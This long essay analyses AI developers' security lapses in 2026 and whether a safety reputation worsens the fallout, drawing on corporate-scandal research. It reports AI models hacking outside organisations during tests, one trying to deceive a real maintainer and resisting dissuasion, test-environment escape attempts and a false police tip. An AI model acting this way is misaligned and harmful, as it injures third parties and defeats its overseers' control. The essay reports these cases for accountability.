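In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop a future model from escaping, and he sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would be less than quite bad. They disagree mainly about monitoring. Anthropic expects to notice a misbehaving model before it does serious harm, but thezvi points out that the company missed earlier misbehaviour in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. This makes Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring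 less persuasive, though it doesn't show that a model could get past the controls on weights, which are a separate barrier.

#### How far to trust a self-report

Anthropic wrote the August report itself. According to thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not, and he thinks it should next time. GovAI says that risk reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Still, the report moderately reassured thezvi. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described but had not expected the company to disclose them all, and he assumes it did not leave out the worst.

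The report's admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances, since Anthropic gains little by inventing a weakness. Outsiders can reasonably accept that the company's protections do not extend to state attackers. The claim that they stop criminal syndicates is in the company's favour, and nobody outside has publicly tested it.

Strong protection for a model's weights does not prevent unauthorised people from using the model. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a key that let them use models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic found out through an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or breached the company's core networks, which offers limited reassurance.

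### What people at OpenAI have described

In July 2025, the Financial Times described OpenAI's precautions, based on sources at the company. According to Babel's Ukrainian-language summary of the article, OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly distilling its models.

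By this account, OpenAI kept much of its own technology on systems disconnected from the internet and other networks. Employees needed a fingerprint scan to enter some rooms. To protect its model weights, OpenAI allowed no connection to the internet without specific approval. A policy of "information tenting" reduced the number of employees who could see new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry "tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. To oversee protection against cyber threats, OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board and hired Dane Stuckey, previously security chief at the software company Palantir.

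These measures resemble what Rosen says a company needs against a highly capable state, so it is surprising that OpenAI was still at or below SL3 seventeen months later. The measures may have covered only some of its systems, or SL4 may demand much more. The sources may also have described OpenAI's security too favorably, since the company had reason to look well guarded after accusing a rival of copying it.

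Most of these precautions would not have stopped the copying that OpenAI complained about, because an ordinary customer can collect a model's outputs. A company has to prevent distillation by watching how customers use the model, and Babel says OpenAI added protections of that kind too.

### What the companies publish

The best-documented comparison across the industry is the scorecard by Wang and colleagues, which covers the White House promises of 16 companies. The researchers made 480 yes-or-no decisions based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. Two of them scored every item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

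The average score across all the commitments was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on all three indicators in that category.

| Indicator | What the company had promised | Who got the point |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices | To store and work with weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
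| Insider-threat programme | To detect insider threats as well as it does for its most valuable trade secrets | Anthropic |
| Limits on access | To let only staff whose jobs require it reach the weights | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 22.9%, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. In the text, the researchers count Palantir among the eleven companies with zero and say that no company got full marks. In the score tables, Palantir has all three points, which raises the total to 11 out of 48. The lower figure fits the rest of the text better, including the overall score it gives for Palantir.

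Either figure reflects what companies publish about their security, so a company that guards its weights very well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Amazon got the point for cybersecurity practices and Google didn't, but few people would conclude that Google's weights are easier to steal. Some of the zeros are also uninformative because, as the researchers acknowledge, the White House asked for the same protection of weights from companies that largely do not develop models.

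Anthropic's results show the same problem. It did not get the point for limiting access to weights, even though it had published detailed plans for doing so two months before the cut-off date. Perhaps the researchers did not count plans as evidence of practice. Anthropic has since publicly described its two-party approval and would probably get the point today. It would then have full marks for weight security in the same year that the Financial Times placed it at or just below SL3. Those results would be compatible, because the scorecard covers whether a company has documented certain basic practices, while RAND's scale rates security by which attackers a company can stop.

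The study is more useful as evidence that companies could disclose more than they do. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, and the researchers argue that the others could probably publish as much without weakening their security. They also praise Anthropic for a web page, last updated in July 2026, that lists its commitments alongside what it has done about them, but they add that such a page doesn't show whether the company meets any particular standard.

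The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, two non-profits, publish broader ratings of how AI companies manage risk. These ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they too are better at revealing a missing policy than a weak defence.

### What security certificates show

Business customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, both of which involve an outsider looking at internal evidence. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security, in which it identifies its risks, decides what to do about them and checks the results. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to managing AI, including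 matters that have little to do with theft.

An auditor might check whether the company promptly closed former employees' accounts or reviewed its access logs. These routines stop many ordinary attacks, and a company that neglected them would be unlikely to stop more sophisticated ones. But none of these standards requires the auditor to attack the company with the skill and budget of an intelligence agency, or requires the company to reach a particular RAND level. The company also has considerable say over which systems the audit covers, so a certificate for a customer-facing product may not cover the research systems where an unreleased model is kept.

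In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic proposed an executive council that would follow an approach "aligned with ISO 27001" and listed separate controls for model weights. A customer worried about stolen weights would learn more by asking whether an outsider had tested those controls and what kind of attacker the tester had imitated.

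## How were the lapses of 2026 judged against what the companies had said?

Journalists and critics mostly judged the lapses of 2026 against the companies' public image, because few of the lapses broke a specific security promise. Most of those promises concern model weights, and nobody is known to have taken weights in the incidents that drew the most attention. Anthropic's safety brand clearly made its lapses more newsworthy, but there is much less evidence that it made them more damaging to the company.

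### The leaks of March 2026

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, known inside the company as both Mythos and Capybara. According to the draft, the model was larger and more capable than Anthropic's existing Opus models and posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, describes the exposure as inadvertent and mentions no model weights or customer data among the files.

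The early disclosure probably did little direct damage, because a company that drafts an announcement intends to publish it eventually. But it was embarrassing, because Anthropic had failed to secure its own files while preparing to warn people that a model could help hackers.

Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. This code was the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other programs and limits its behaviour. The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. The code was public for about three hours, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investor site. That was long enough for outsiders to copy it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of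 its own source code* reports that they were analysing it within hours, and that competitors could study dozens of features Anthropic had built but not released.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is right in the narrow sense that nobody broke in, but the company's secrets still became public.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that large companies usually require several checks before code goes out, and that Anthropic seemed to lack such a process. He suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. If so, the employee was not at fault, but the company's process was inadequate, because it let half a million lines of internal code go out. Anthropic had also made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code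 in February 2025, and critics could fairly hold a repeated error against any company.

Axios centered its coverage on the contrast between Anthropic's safety brand and the leak. It wrote that the leak added to doubts about how well the self-described "safety-first AI lab" protects its own secrets, but judged that Anthropic would survive it. Nolan focused more on the practical consequences. Paz worried mainly that the code revealed how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help sophisticated attackers get around the safeguards on its models. The leak therefore had some bearing on safety, though competitors probably gained the most from it.

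Neither leak broke the promises that Anthropic had made to governments or in its safety framework. Those promises cover model weights, and Anthropic had not promised the public that it would keep its source code or draft blog posts secret. The critics assumed more broadly that a company careful about the dangers of AI is careful in general. The leaks are good evidence against that assumption, but weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights, which have separate controls. A company can require two people to approve any access to its weights and still let a faulty software release through.

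### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave a few major companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, access to Mythos Preview. It kept the model from everyone else because hackers might exploit it. Miller reports that a small group of unauthorised users from a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors helped them. This appears to be the lapse that The Next Web reported, in which nobody took the model's weights. Miller adds that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

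This lapse was more serious for Anthropic than the two leaks, even though less became public. Restricting access was the main safeguard on Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Despite that sacrifice, some unapproved users had access from the first day. Anthropic also could not blame a simple mistake, because people had deliberately used access they were not supposed to have.

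Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* described the model as "open on day one to anyone who found the door". That exaggerates, since the group that got in needed help from inside a contractor, but the lapse did contradict what the company had said. One security expert told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got in, then China already had too. The worry is reasonable, but the expert inferred this from the weakness of the barrier, and no evidence has emerged that China got in.

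OpenAI had a lapse at about the same time. GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models appeared in Codex, its programming tool, and some paying customers tried GPT-5.5 before OpenAI removed it. Miller covers both incidents in one article and treats OpenAI's as the lesser one, a menu error that exposed no weights or data. In both cases outsiders ran a model that the developer had not meant them to have. But OpenAI's lapse was short and accidental, and OpenAI had not said that these models were too dangerous for the public. What Anthropic had said about Mythos could therefore account for much of the difference in how people judged the two lapses, even if its general reputation had no effect.

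OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was right, the unauthorised use did little harm and mainly showed that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and a company that only wanted publicity would probably not have given up months of its lead, though the estimate of months is Amodei's own.

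### The containment failures of summer 2026

Between July and September, four companies admitted that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Company | What happened | Who made it public, and when | The company's explanation | Press and officials | Customers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
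| OpenAI | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company | Hugging Face reported an intrusion in mid-July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | The system had reduced guardrails because it should have been in an isolated environment | The most prominent case; a US senator later demanded that OpenAI withdraw its newest model if it could not guarantee safety | Researchers' concerns led it to delay a later model; effect on customers unclear |
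| Anthropic | Its models broke into three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs | A misconfigured test | Letters from two senators, one addressed to three companies | A researcher resigned in September and criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI; effect on customers unclear |
| Meta | Its model reached the internet and broke into another company | Meta, 5 August | A misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm | One of the three companies in the shared letter | Little reported |
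| Google | Its model broke into three companies in May | Google, 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal | The break-ins happened during a test of the model's cybersecurity capabilities | Little reported beyond the news itself | Little reported |

The incidents had a contractor in common. Irregular, a start-up that tests the security of AI models, was running the tests at Meta and Google. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that one vendor connected those three companies. Irregular said that the Meta episode involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Companies with very different reputations therefore failed in similar ways, partly because they had bought the same service, and Anthropic's containment was evidently no better than Meta's despite its brand.

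Using a contractor does not excuse the developers, because they chose the firm and their models attacked real organisations. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach the internet, but not why it kept attacking once there.

Anthropic damaged its credibility when it explained the incidents to Congress. It wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retracted the letter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In October it disclosed another incident from the summer, in which Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to dissuade from its attack, even after it was told that it was dealing with real people. A misconfigured test cannot explain that. Giving legislators a reassuring explanation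 and then retracting it is arguably worse than the original break-ins for a company that asks the public to trust its judgement about AI risk.

OpenAI's list of incidents kept growing. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. OpenAI said the next day that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that the agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

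### Did critics judge Anthropic more harshly?

Google is the best company to compare with Anthropic because a model from each broke into three organisations and both companies were reportedly using Irregular. Associated Press covered the two cases in almost the same words, writing that Anthropic "says its systems hacked 3 organizations" and that Google "says its Gemini AI hacked 3 companies". Its heading for Meta, "Meta's Muse goes rogue", was more dramatic than either. News agencies write more neutrally than most outlets, so this shows only that not every outlet treated Anthropic more harshly.

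Elected officials were not consistently harder on Anthropic either. IBTimes UK's *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words'* reports that on 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting each company's pledge to stop or pause if its technology became too dangerous. He held Anthropic to its 2023 promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February. He used Meta's pledge in the same way, though Meta has never had much of a reputation for safety, so a written promise was enough to attract the charge of inconsistency. He did not address the letter to Google, possibly because it had not yet disclosed its own break-ins.

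In September, several members of Congress replied publicly to Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown, and the Tribune collected their responses in *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna dismissed Amodei's proposals as inadequate. Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership on safety but also asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Senator Chris Van Hollen made the toughest demand, writing that OpenAI should remove GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee safety and monitor the model effectively.

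Senator Elizabeth Warren did single out Anthropic. In a letter to Amodei on 27 October, she set the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" beside its plan for the largest share offering in history, according to Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*. She added that safety tests were hard to trust after models from several developers, including Anthropic, "have broken through security controls and hacked external systems autonomously". But she was writing because Anthropic's S-1 had become public the day before, and much of her letter concerned the risk to people whose retirement savings would end up in Anthropic shares. OpenAI had no share offering under way.

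The harshest attacks on Anthropic came from people who work on AI safety, and they were not about security. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build more powerful AI. A spokesperson replied that the company had sought to show that AI could be built carefully and still succeed commercially, and remained true to that vision.

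The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. None of the charges was about the leaks or break-ins.

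The signatories also accused Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public. The brand exposes Anthropic to this charge of hypocrisy, which its rivals mostly avoid. But the critics directed the charge at the company's strategy, and by November they had largely stopped discussing the spring leaks. In The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment after the listing, columnists ask whether the mission can survive shareholders and whether the company should have so much power, but none of them mentions the leaks.

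#### What else could explain the differences

Severity probably explains most of the attention OpenAI received. Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the most severe incident the company had seen, and it involved hundreds of agents working together. The number of incidents also matters, since five of the ten entries in the Associated Press timeline concern OpenAI (one only tentatively), while three concern Anthropic and Meta and Google have one each.

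Google and Meta are enormous companies that the public knows for search and social media, so a failed AI test is a small part of what people hear about them. Anthropic, by contrast, makes little besides AI models. It was also preparing a record share offering that autumn, which would have brought extra scrutiny to any company.

Openness is the hardest factor to allow for, because it determines which lapses become public. Anthropic publishes how often its models misbehave in tests. For example, it reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments where the model could not complete the task any other way. A company that never measured such a rate, or kept it private, would give reporters no figure to quote.

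There are only four companies, and they differ in too many ways for any comparison to isolate the effect of the safety brand. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the brand changed the wording of some coverage, especially of the code leak, and gave critics a ready contrast. Anthropic does not appear to have fared worse than OpenAI on the containment failures, where the lapses were most alike.

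### What the lapses cost

Embarrassing coverage harms a company only if it leads to lost sales, staff or capital. The direct harm from the code leak was that competitors got a look at Anthropic's plans, which would have helped them just as much if Anthropic had no reputation for safety.

There is little sign of lost sales. In June, *Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Begeek, reported that the company's sales to businesses were still rising and had overtaken OpenAI's. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports came after the spring lapses but describe the period before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins on 30 July, so they don't show whether the break-ins affected sales. Fast growth can also hide losses, since some customers may have bought less than they otherwise would have. Only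 the companies' own sales records could show that.

In June the White House raised a security vulnerability whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. The government then imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts. The Associated Press timeline records no comparable order against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, or against Meta or Google. The government appears to have punished Anthropic more for a disputed weakness than it punished OpenAI for an actual break-in.

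The political feud makes this hard to interpret. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February, and in July a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, claimed that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* says that nobody knew whether the White House was also reacting to reports that Anthropic had given more companies access to Mythos without its permission. Officials may have wanted to act against Anthropic in any case. The safety brand could still be part of the cause, since it is based partly on Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses. But in that case the brand cost Anthropic money by putting it in conflict with the government, which is different from people punishing the company for not doing what it said it would.

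The departures are also poor evidence of a hypocrisy penalty. Jacob Coxon, the best-known person to leave, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and only a few months at Anthropic. His complaint was about the race to build superintelligence, but news reports tended to call him an Anthropic researcher, which was accurate but made the story look more like a judgment of one company. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* notes that his warning drew a broader reaction in Congress than earlier ones from staff at either company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, said publicly that Coxon was correct.

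Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This was about six weeks after it admitted that its models had broken into three organisations. The claim may be true, given how its competitors were doing, but the question was whether the safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic answered by comparing them with other companies'.

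Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering and a further $26 billion privately, the largest such sale on record, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The lapses therefore had not ruined the company's reputation with investors, though the price might have been somewhat higher without them.

The share price since then is not much help. Nolan gives about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later, but Boursorama gives only about $1.27 trillion for the first day, so some of the apparent fall may come from different ways of counting the shares. The shares rose by more than 10% on 30 November, when Amodei announced a delay in training the next model, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company that day,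 which forced some funds to buy.

The setbacks easiest to connect with the lapses are ones the companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, until it was confident of additional safeguards, and held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By this measure OpenAI, whose containment failures were worse, was probably set back at least as much as Anthropic.

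### A higher standard, or credit for owning up?

According to the Russian technology site 3DNews, Malo Bourgon argues that a company claiming special responsibility should meet a higher standard. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The position is reasonable, because Anthropic has asked for trust by saying it is more careful than others, and it has gained staff and customers partly for that reason. Someone who relied on the claim is entitled to complain if it turns out to be false, even if every competitor is worse.

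Amodei seems to accept the principle. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he said Anthropic wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". People disagree about whether the company has met such a standard. thezvi describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's image, including the retracted letter to Congress. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, such as delaying Mythos and publishing detailed reports on its models. thezvi agrees that these sacrifices were large. But he thinks even the best available company can fall short of what the situation requires, and he counts Anthropic's operations among the things it needs to fix.

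The spring lapses support Bourgon's view better than the summer ones do. Any well-run software company should be able to avoid accidentally publishing draft documents and source code, so in the spring Anthropic fell below an ordinary standard, not just a special one. Containing a model that is actively looking for ways out is a newer and harder problem, which nobody in the industry had solved. Anthropic can reasonably ask for more patience with that failure, though it had warned about the danger for longer than most.

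People who give Anthropic credit for owning up point to how the cases came to light. It searched its own records and published what it found. Google disclosed its break-ins four months after they happened, when a newspaper asked. Counting known lapses rewards the company that looks less hard, and Anthropic's own figures show by how much. It found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or one in every 47,000. Suppose that another company's models misbehave just as often, but it reviews only 10,000 runs. It should expect to find

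10,000 / 47,000 ≈ 0.21 incidents,

and if the incidents are independent, its chance of finding none at all is about e^(−0.21), or 81%. It could then tell the public, quite honestly, that it had found no problems.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing its failures rather than hiding them, but the failures still count. It began its search only after OpenAI's incident had become public, and it had missed the break-ins while they were happening. Its later disclosures were also slow. On 18 July one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam, and the public did not learn of it until 9 October.

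Openness can also draw criticism when there has been no lapse. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff. In November METR reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's appeals to slow down, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) treated it as support for Coxon's warning. Both articles used the evidence fairly, and that evidence existed only because Anthropic had let METR in. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

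## Does a good reputation soften the damage from a lapse or make it worse?

A good reputation can do either. Researchers who study corporate scandals have found that general goodwill tends to protect a company, while a good reputation in the same field as the failure tends to make the reaction harsher. In the first effect, which management scholars call buffering, people give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt. The second is the hypocrisy penalty, the extra damage a lapse does because it contradicts what the company said about itself. Four AI developers are too few to show which effect is stronger, but there are far more cases in other industries, and psychologists have tested parts of the question in experiments.

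### Goodwill as insurance

A good reputation may soften the damage from a lapse because it affects how people judge the company's intent. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, argued that good deeds earn a company "moral capital" with the communities and groups it deals with. When the company later does harm, people use its record to judge whether it was malicious, reckless or just unlucky, and they punish it less if they conclude that it made an honest mistake. Godfrey compared this to insurance, because the company pays for good works in ordinary years and benefits in a bad one. The insurance covers assets that depend on relationships, such as the loyalty of staff and customers.

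Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested this on 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They used an event study, which measures how far a share price moves beyond what the wider market would lead one to expect. In the usual form, the abnormal return on a given day is

AR = R − (α + βR_m),

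where R is the return on the company's shares, R_m is the return on the market, and α and β describe how the shares normally move with the market. For example, take a company with α = 0 and β = 1.2 on a day when the market falls by 1%. Its shares should fall by 1.2%. If they fall by 4% on the day a regulator sues, the abnormal return is −2.8%, which would cost the shareholders of a $50 billion company $1.4 billion. Buffering would show up as a smaller abnormal loss for companies with a better social record.

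Godfrey and his colleagues found an insurance-like benefit from good works aimed at society at large or at groups with no direct business relationship to the company, but not from those aimed at trading partners. This is probably because treating a customer well looks like ordinary business and reveals little about the company's character.

A safety brand combines work that looks like a contribution to society, such as publishing safety research that rivals can use for free, with work that looks like good service, such as selling businesses a model they can control. When Amodei credits Anthropic's safety work for its commercial success, he may make the brand less able to soften the damage from a lapse, because he gives people a reason to see the company's good deeds as selfish.

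The study measures only investors' reactions over a few days, so it misses customers who leave a year later. Companies with good social records may also commit milder offences or be better run, and either could make their losses smaller even if goodwill had no effect.

### Why a good name can be a liability

*The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) tested two competing predictions on car recalls in the United States between 1975 and 1999. A defect might hurt a well-regarded carmaker more because buyers expected better from it, or less because opinions about carmakers change slowly. The evidence favoured the first prediction, because carmakers with a high reputation suffered a larger market penalty after recalls.

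Buyers don't need to be angry for this to happen. Suppose that customers think a company is careful with probability p. A careful company has a certain kind of lapse in a given year with probability a, and a careless one with probability b. Once the lapse has happened, customers should revise their estimate to

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table shows the result for two companies, using invented figures. Customers initially think the trusted company is 90% likely to be careful and the unproven one 50% likely.

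| Kind of lapse | Trusted company afterwards | Unproven company afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies sometimes have it too (a = 10%, b = 40%) | 69% | 20% |
| Careful companies almost never have it (a = 1%, b = 40%) | 18% | 2% |

After the first kind of lapse, the trusted company loses 21 points and the unproven one loses 30, so reputation softens the damage. After the second kind, the trusted company loses 72 points and the unproven one loses 48, so reputation makes the damage worse. An intrusion by a leading intelligence agency is closer to the first kind, and leaving thousands of internal files open to the public is closer to the second. The trusted company still ends up ahead in both rows, so a good reputation can leave a company better off even when it increases the loss from a lapse.

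#### False signals

Psychologists have found another reason for the penalty, and this one does involve anger. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and three colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of a wrong falsely signals that they don't commit it themselves. The researchers tested the idea in five studies. Condemning a wrong made a person seem morally good, more so than claiming to behave well did. People judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who had lied outright about his own conduct.

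The fourth study tested whether people object to hypocrites' false signal or to their inconsistency. It included "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants did not judge them negatively, even though their actions contradicted their stated values as much as other hypocrites' did. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people saw them as no worse than those who did the same thing and said nothing. The fifth study showed that the admission must concern the same wrong, since hypocrites who admitted to something unrelated were not judged as leniently.

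These experiments asked people to judge individuals in short written scenarios. One had 619 online participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. A company's customers have more at stake and more time to think. Still, the results suggest that an AI company takes a particular risk when it criticises its rivals' recklessness, because listeners will infer more about its own conduct than they would from a boast. They also suggest that admitting a weakness protects a company only if the failure comes from that weakness. Anthropic has said it could not stop the most capable state attackers. That should weaken the charge of hypocrisy if a state steals its weights, but it won't help when an employee publishes source code by mistake.

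In three experiments published in 2009, the marketing researchers Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that people saw a company as more hypocritical when they heard about its high standards before learning of its bad behaviour than when they learned of the bad behaviour first. Companies with a safety brand are usually in the worse position, since they build the brand long before most of their lapses.

#### Claims of virtue and share prices

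The clearest test of the penalty on real companies is *Virtue Rhetoric in Investor Communications* (2023), which covers the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It combined 12 years of data on the companies' unethical conduct with an analysis of how virtuous they had claimed to be in their annual shareholder letters. The researchers looked for misconduct in more than half a million news reports, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2023). Investors reacted worse to misconduct when the company had previously claimed to be virtuous.

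This finding and the insurance study's appear to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Godfrey and his colleagues counted what companies did for society, while the S&P 500 study counted what companies wrote about themselves. Acting takes more money and effort than making claims, so it makes sense that actions would earn forgiveness and claims would invite resentment. A safety brand includes plenty of actions and plenty of claims.

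Investors were more forgiving when they expected a company to be very valuable in the future. This exception could matter a lot in AI, where much of a company's value depends on expected growth. Anthropic's record share offering a few months after its break-ins became public is consistent with this, but it is only one case.

Consumers may be less forgiving than investors. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019), a conference paper, reported two experiments and ten years of data on 3,308 companies and concluded that consumers buy less from companies that claim responsible practices they don't follow.

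#### Compared with whom?

The penalty for hypocrisy also depends on what the hypocrite is compared with. Jordan and Sommers (2022) reviewed the research in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* and concluded that people sometimes, but not always, judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers. In one experiment that Big Think describes, people judged a fictional politician from their own party who had lied about where his campaign money came from. Some had heard him say that lying is never acceptable, and others that it sometimes is. The strict politician seemed more hypocritical and lost more standing when people learned of the lie. But they still considered him more moral than the flexible one and were more willing to vote for him, because the flexible one had already lost their respect by saying that lying could be acceptable.

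This fits with Jordan's experiments because the comparisons differ. A hypocrite does worse than a wrongdoer who kept quiet, but can do better than one who openly defended a lower standard. A lapse may therefore leave a safety-branded AI developer worse off than a rival that never discussed safety, yet better off than one that dismissed it. The politician was also judged by his own supporters, who are usually more loyal than an AI company's customers.

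### Where the reputation and the failure overlap

*Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy* (Janney and Gove, 2011) examines how the stock market reacted as American companies became involved in the stock-option backdating scandal of the mid-2000s. It is the most relevant study for AI companies because it separates a company's general reputation from its reputation in the area where it failed.

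A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 today but traded at $20 two months ago. If the company grants 100,000 options today but dates the grant two months earlier, the executive can buy at $20 and is $1 million ahead on paper. Many companies did this while telling shareholders that they granted options at the current market price. They therefore understated what they paid their executives, and many later had to correct their accounts.

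The scandal makes a good test because many companies did much the same thing and the news came out over a short period. Backdating was clearly a failure of corporate governance, the system by which a board oversees executives on behalf of shareholders. A company could have a good reputation for social responsibility in general, for governance in particular, for both or for neither.

Janney and Gove found that a good general reputation for social responsibility partly protected companies when their involvement in a governance scandal came out. But investors punished companies more if they had a good reputation for governance, the area in which they had failed.

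Hypocrisy is one explanation, but investors may also have simply revised their beliefs. They may have paid extra for shares because they thought the company's board was vigilant. When they learned that the board had missed or approved backdated options, they no longer had a reason to pay extra, whether or not they felt deceived. Share prices don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to a company deciding how to respond, because an apology might reduce anger but would not restore confidence in the board.

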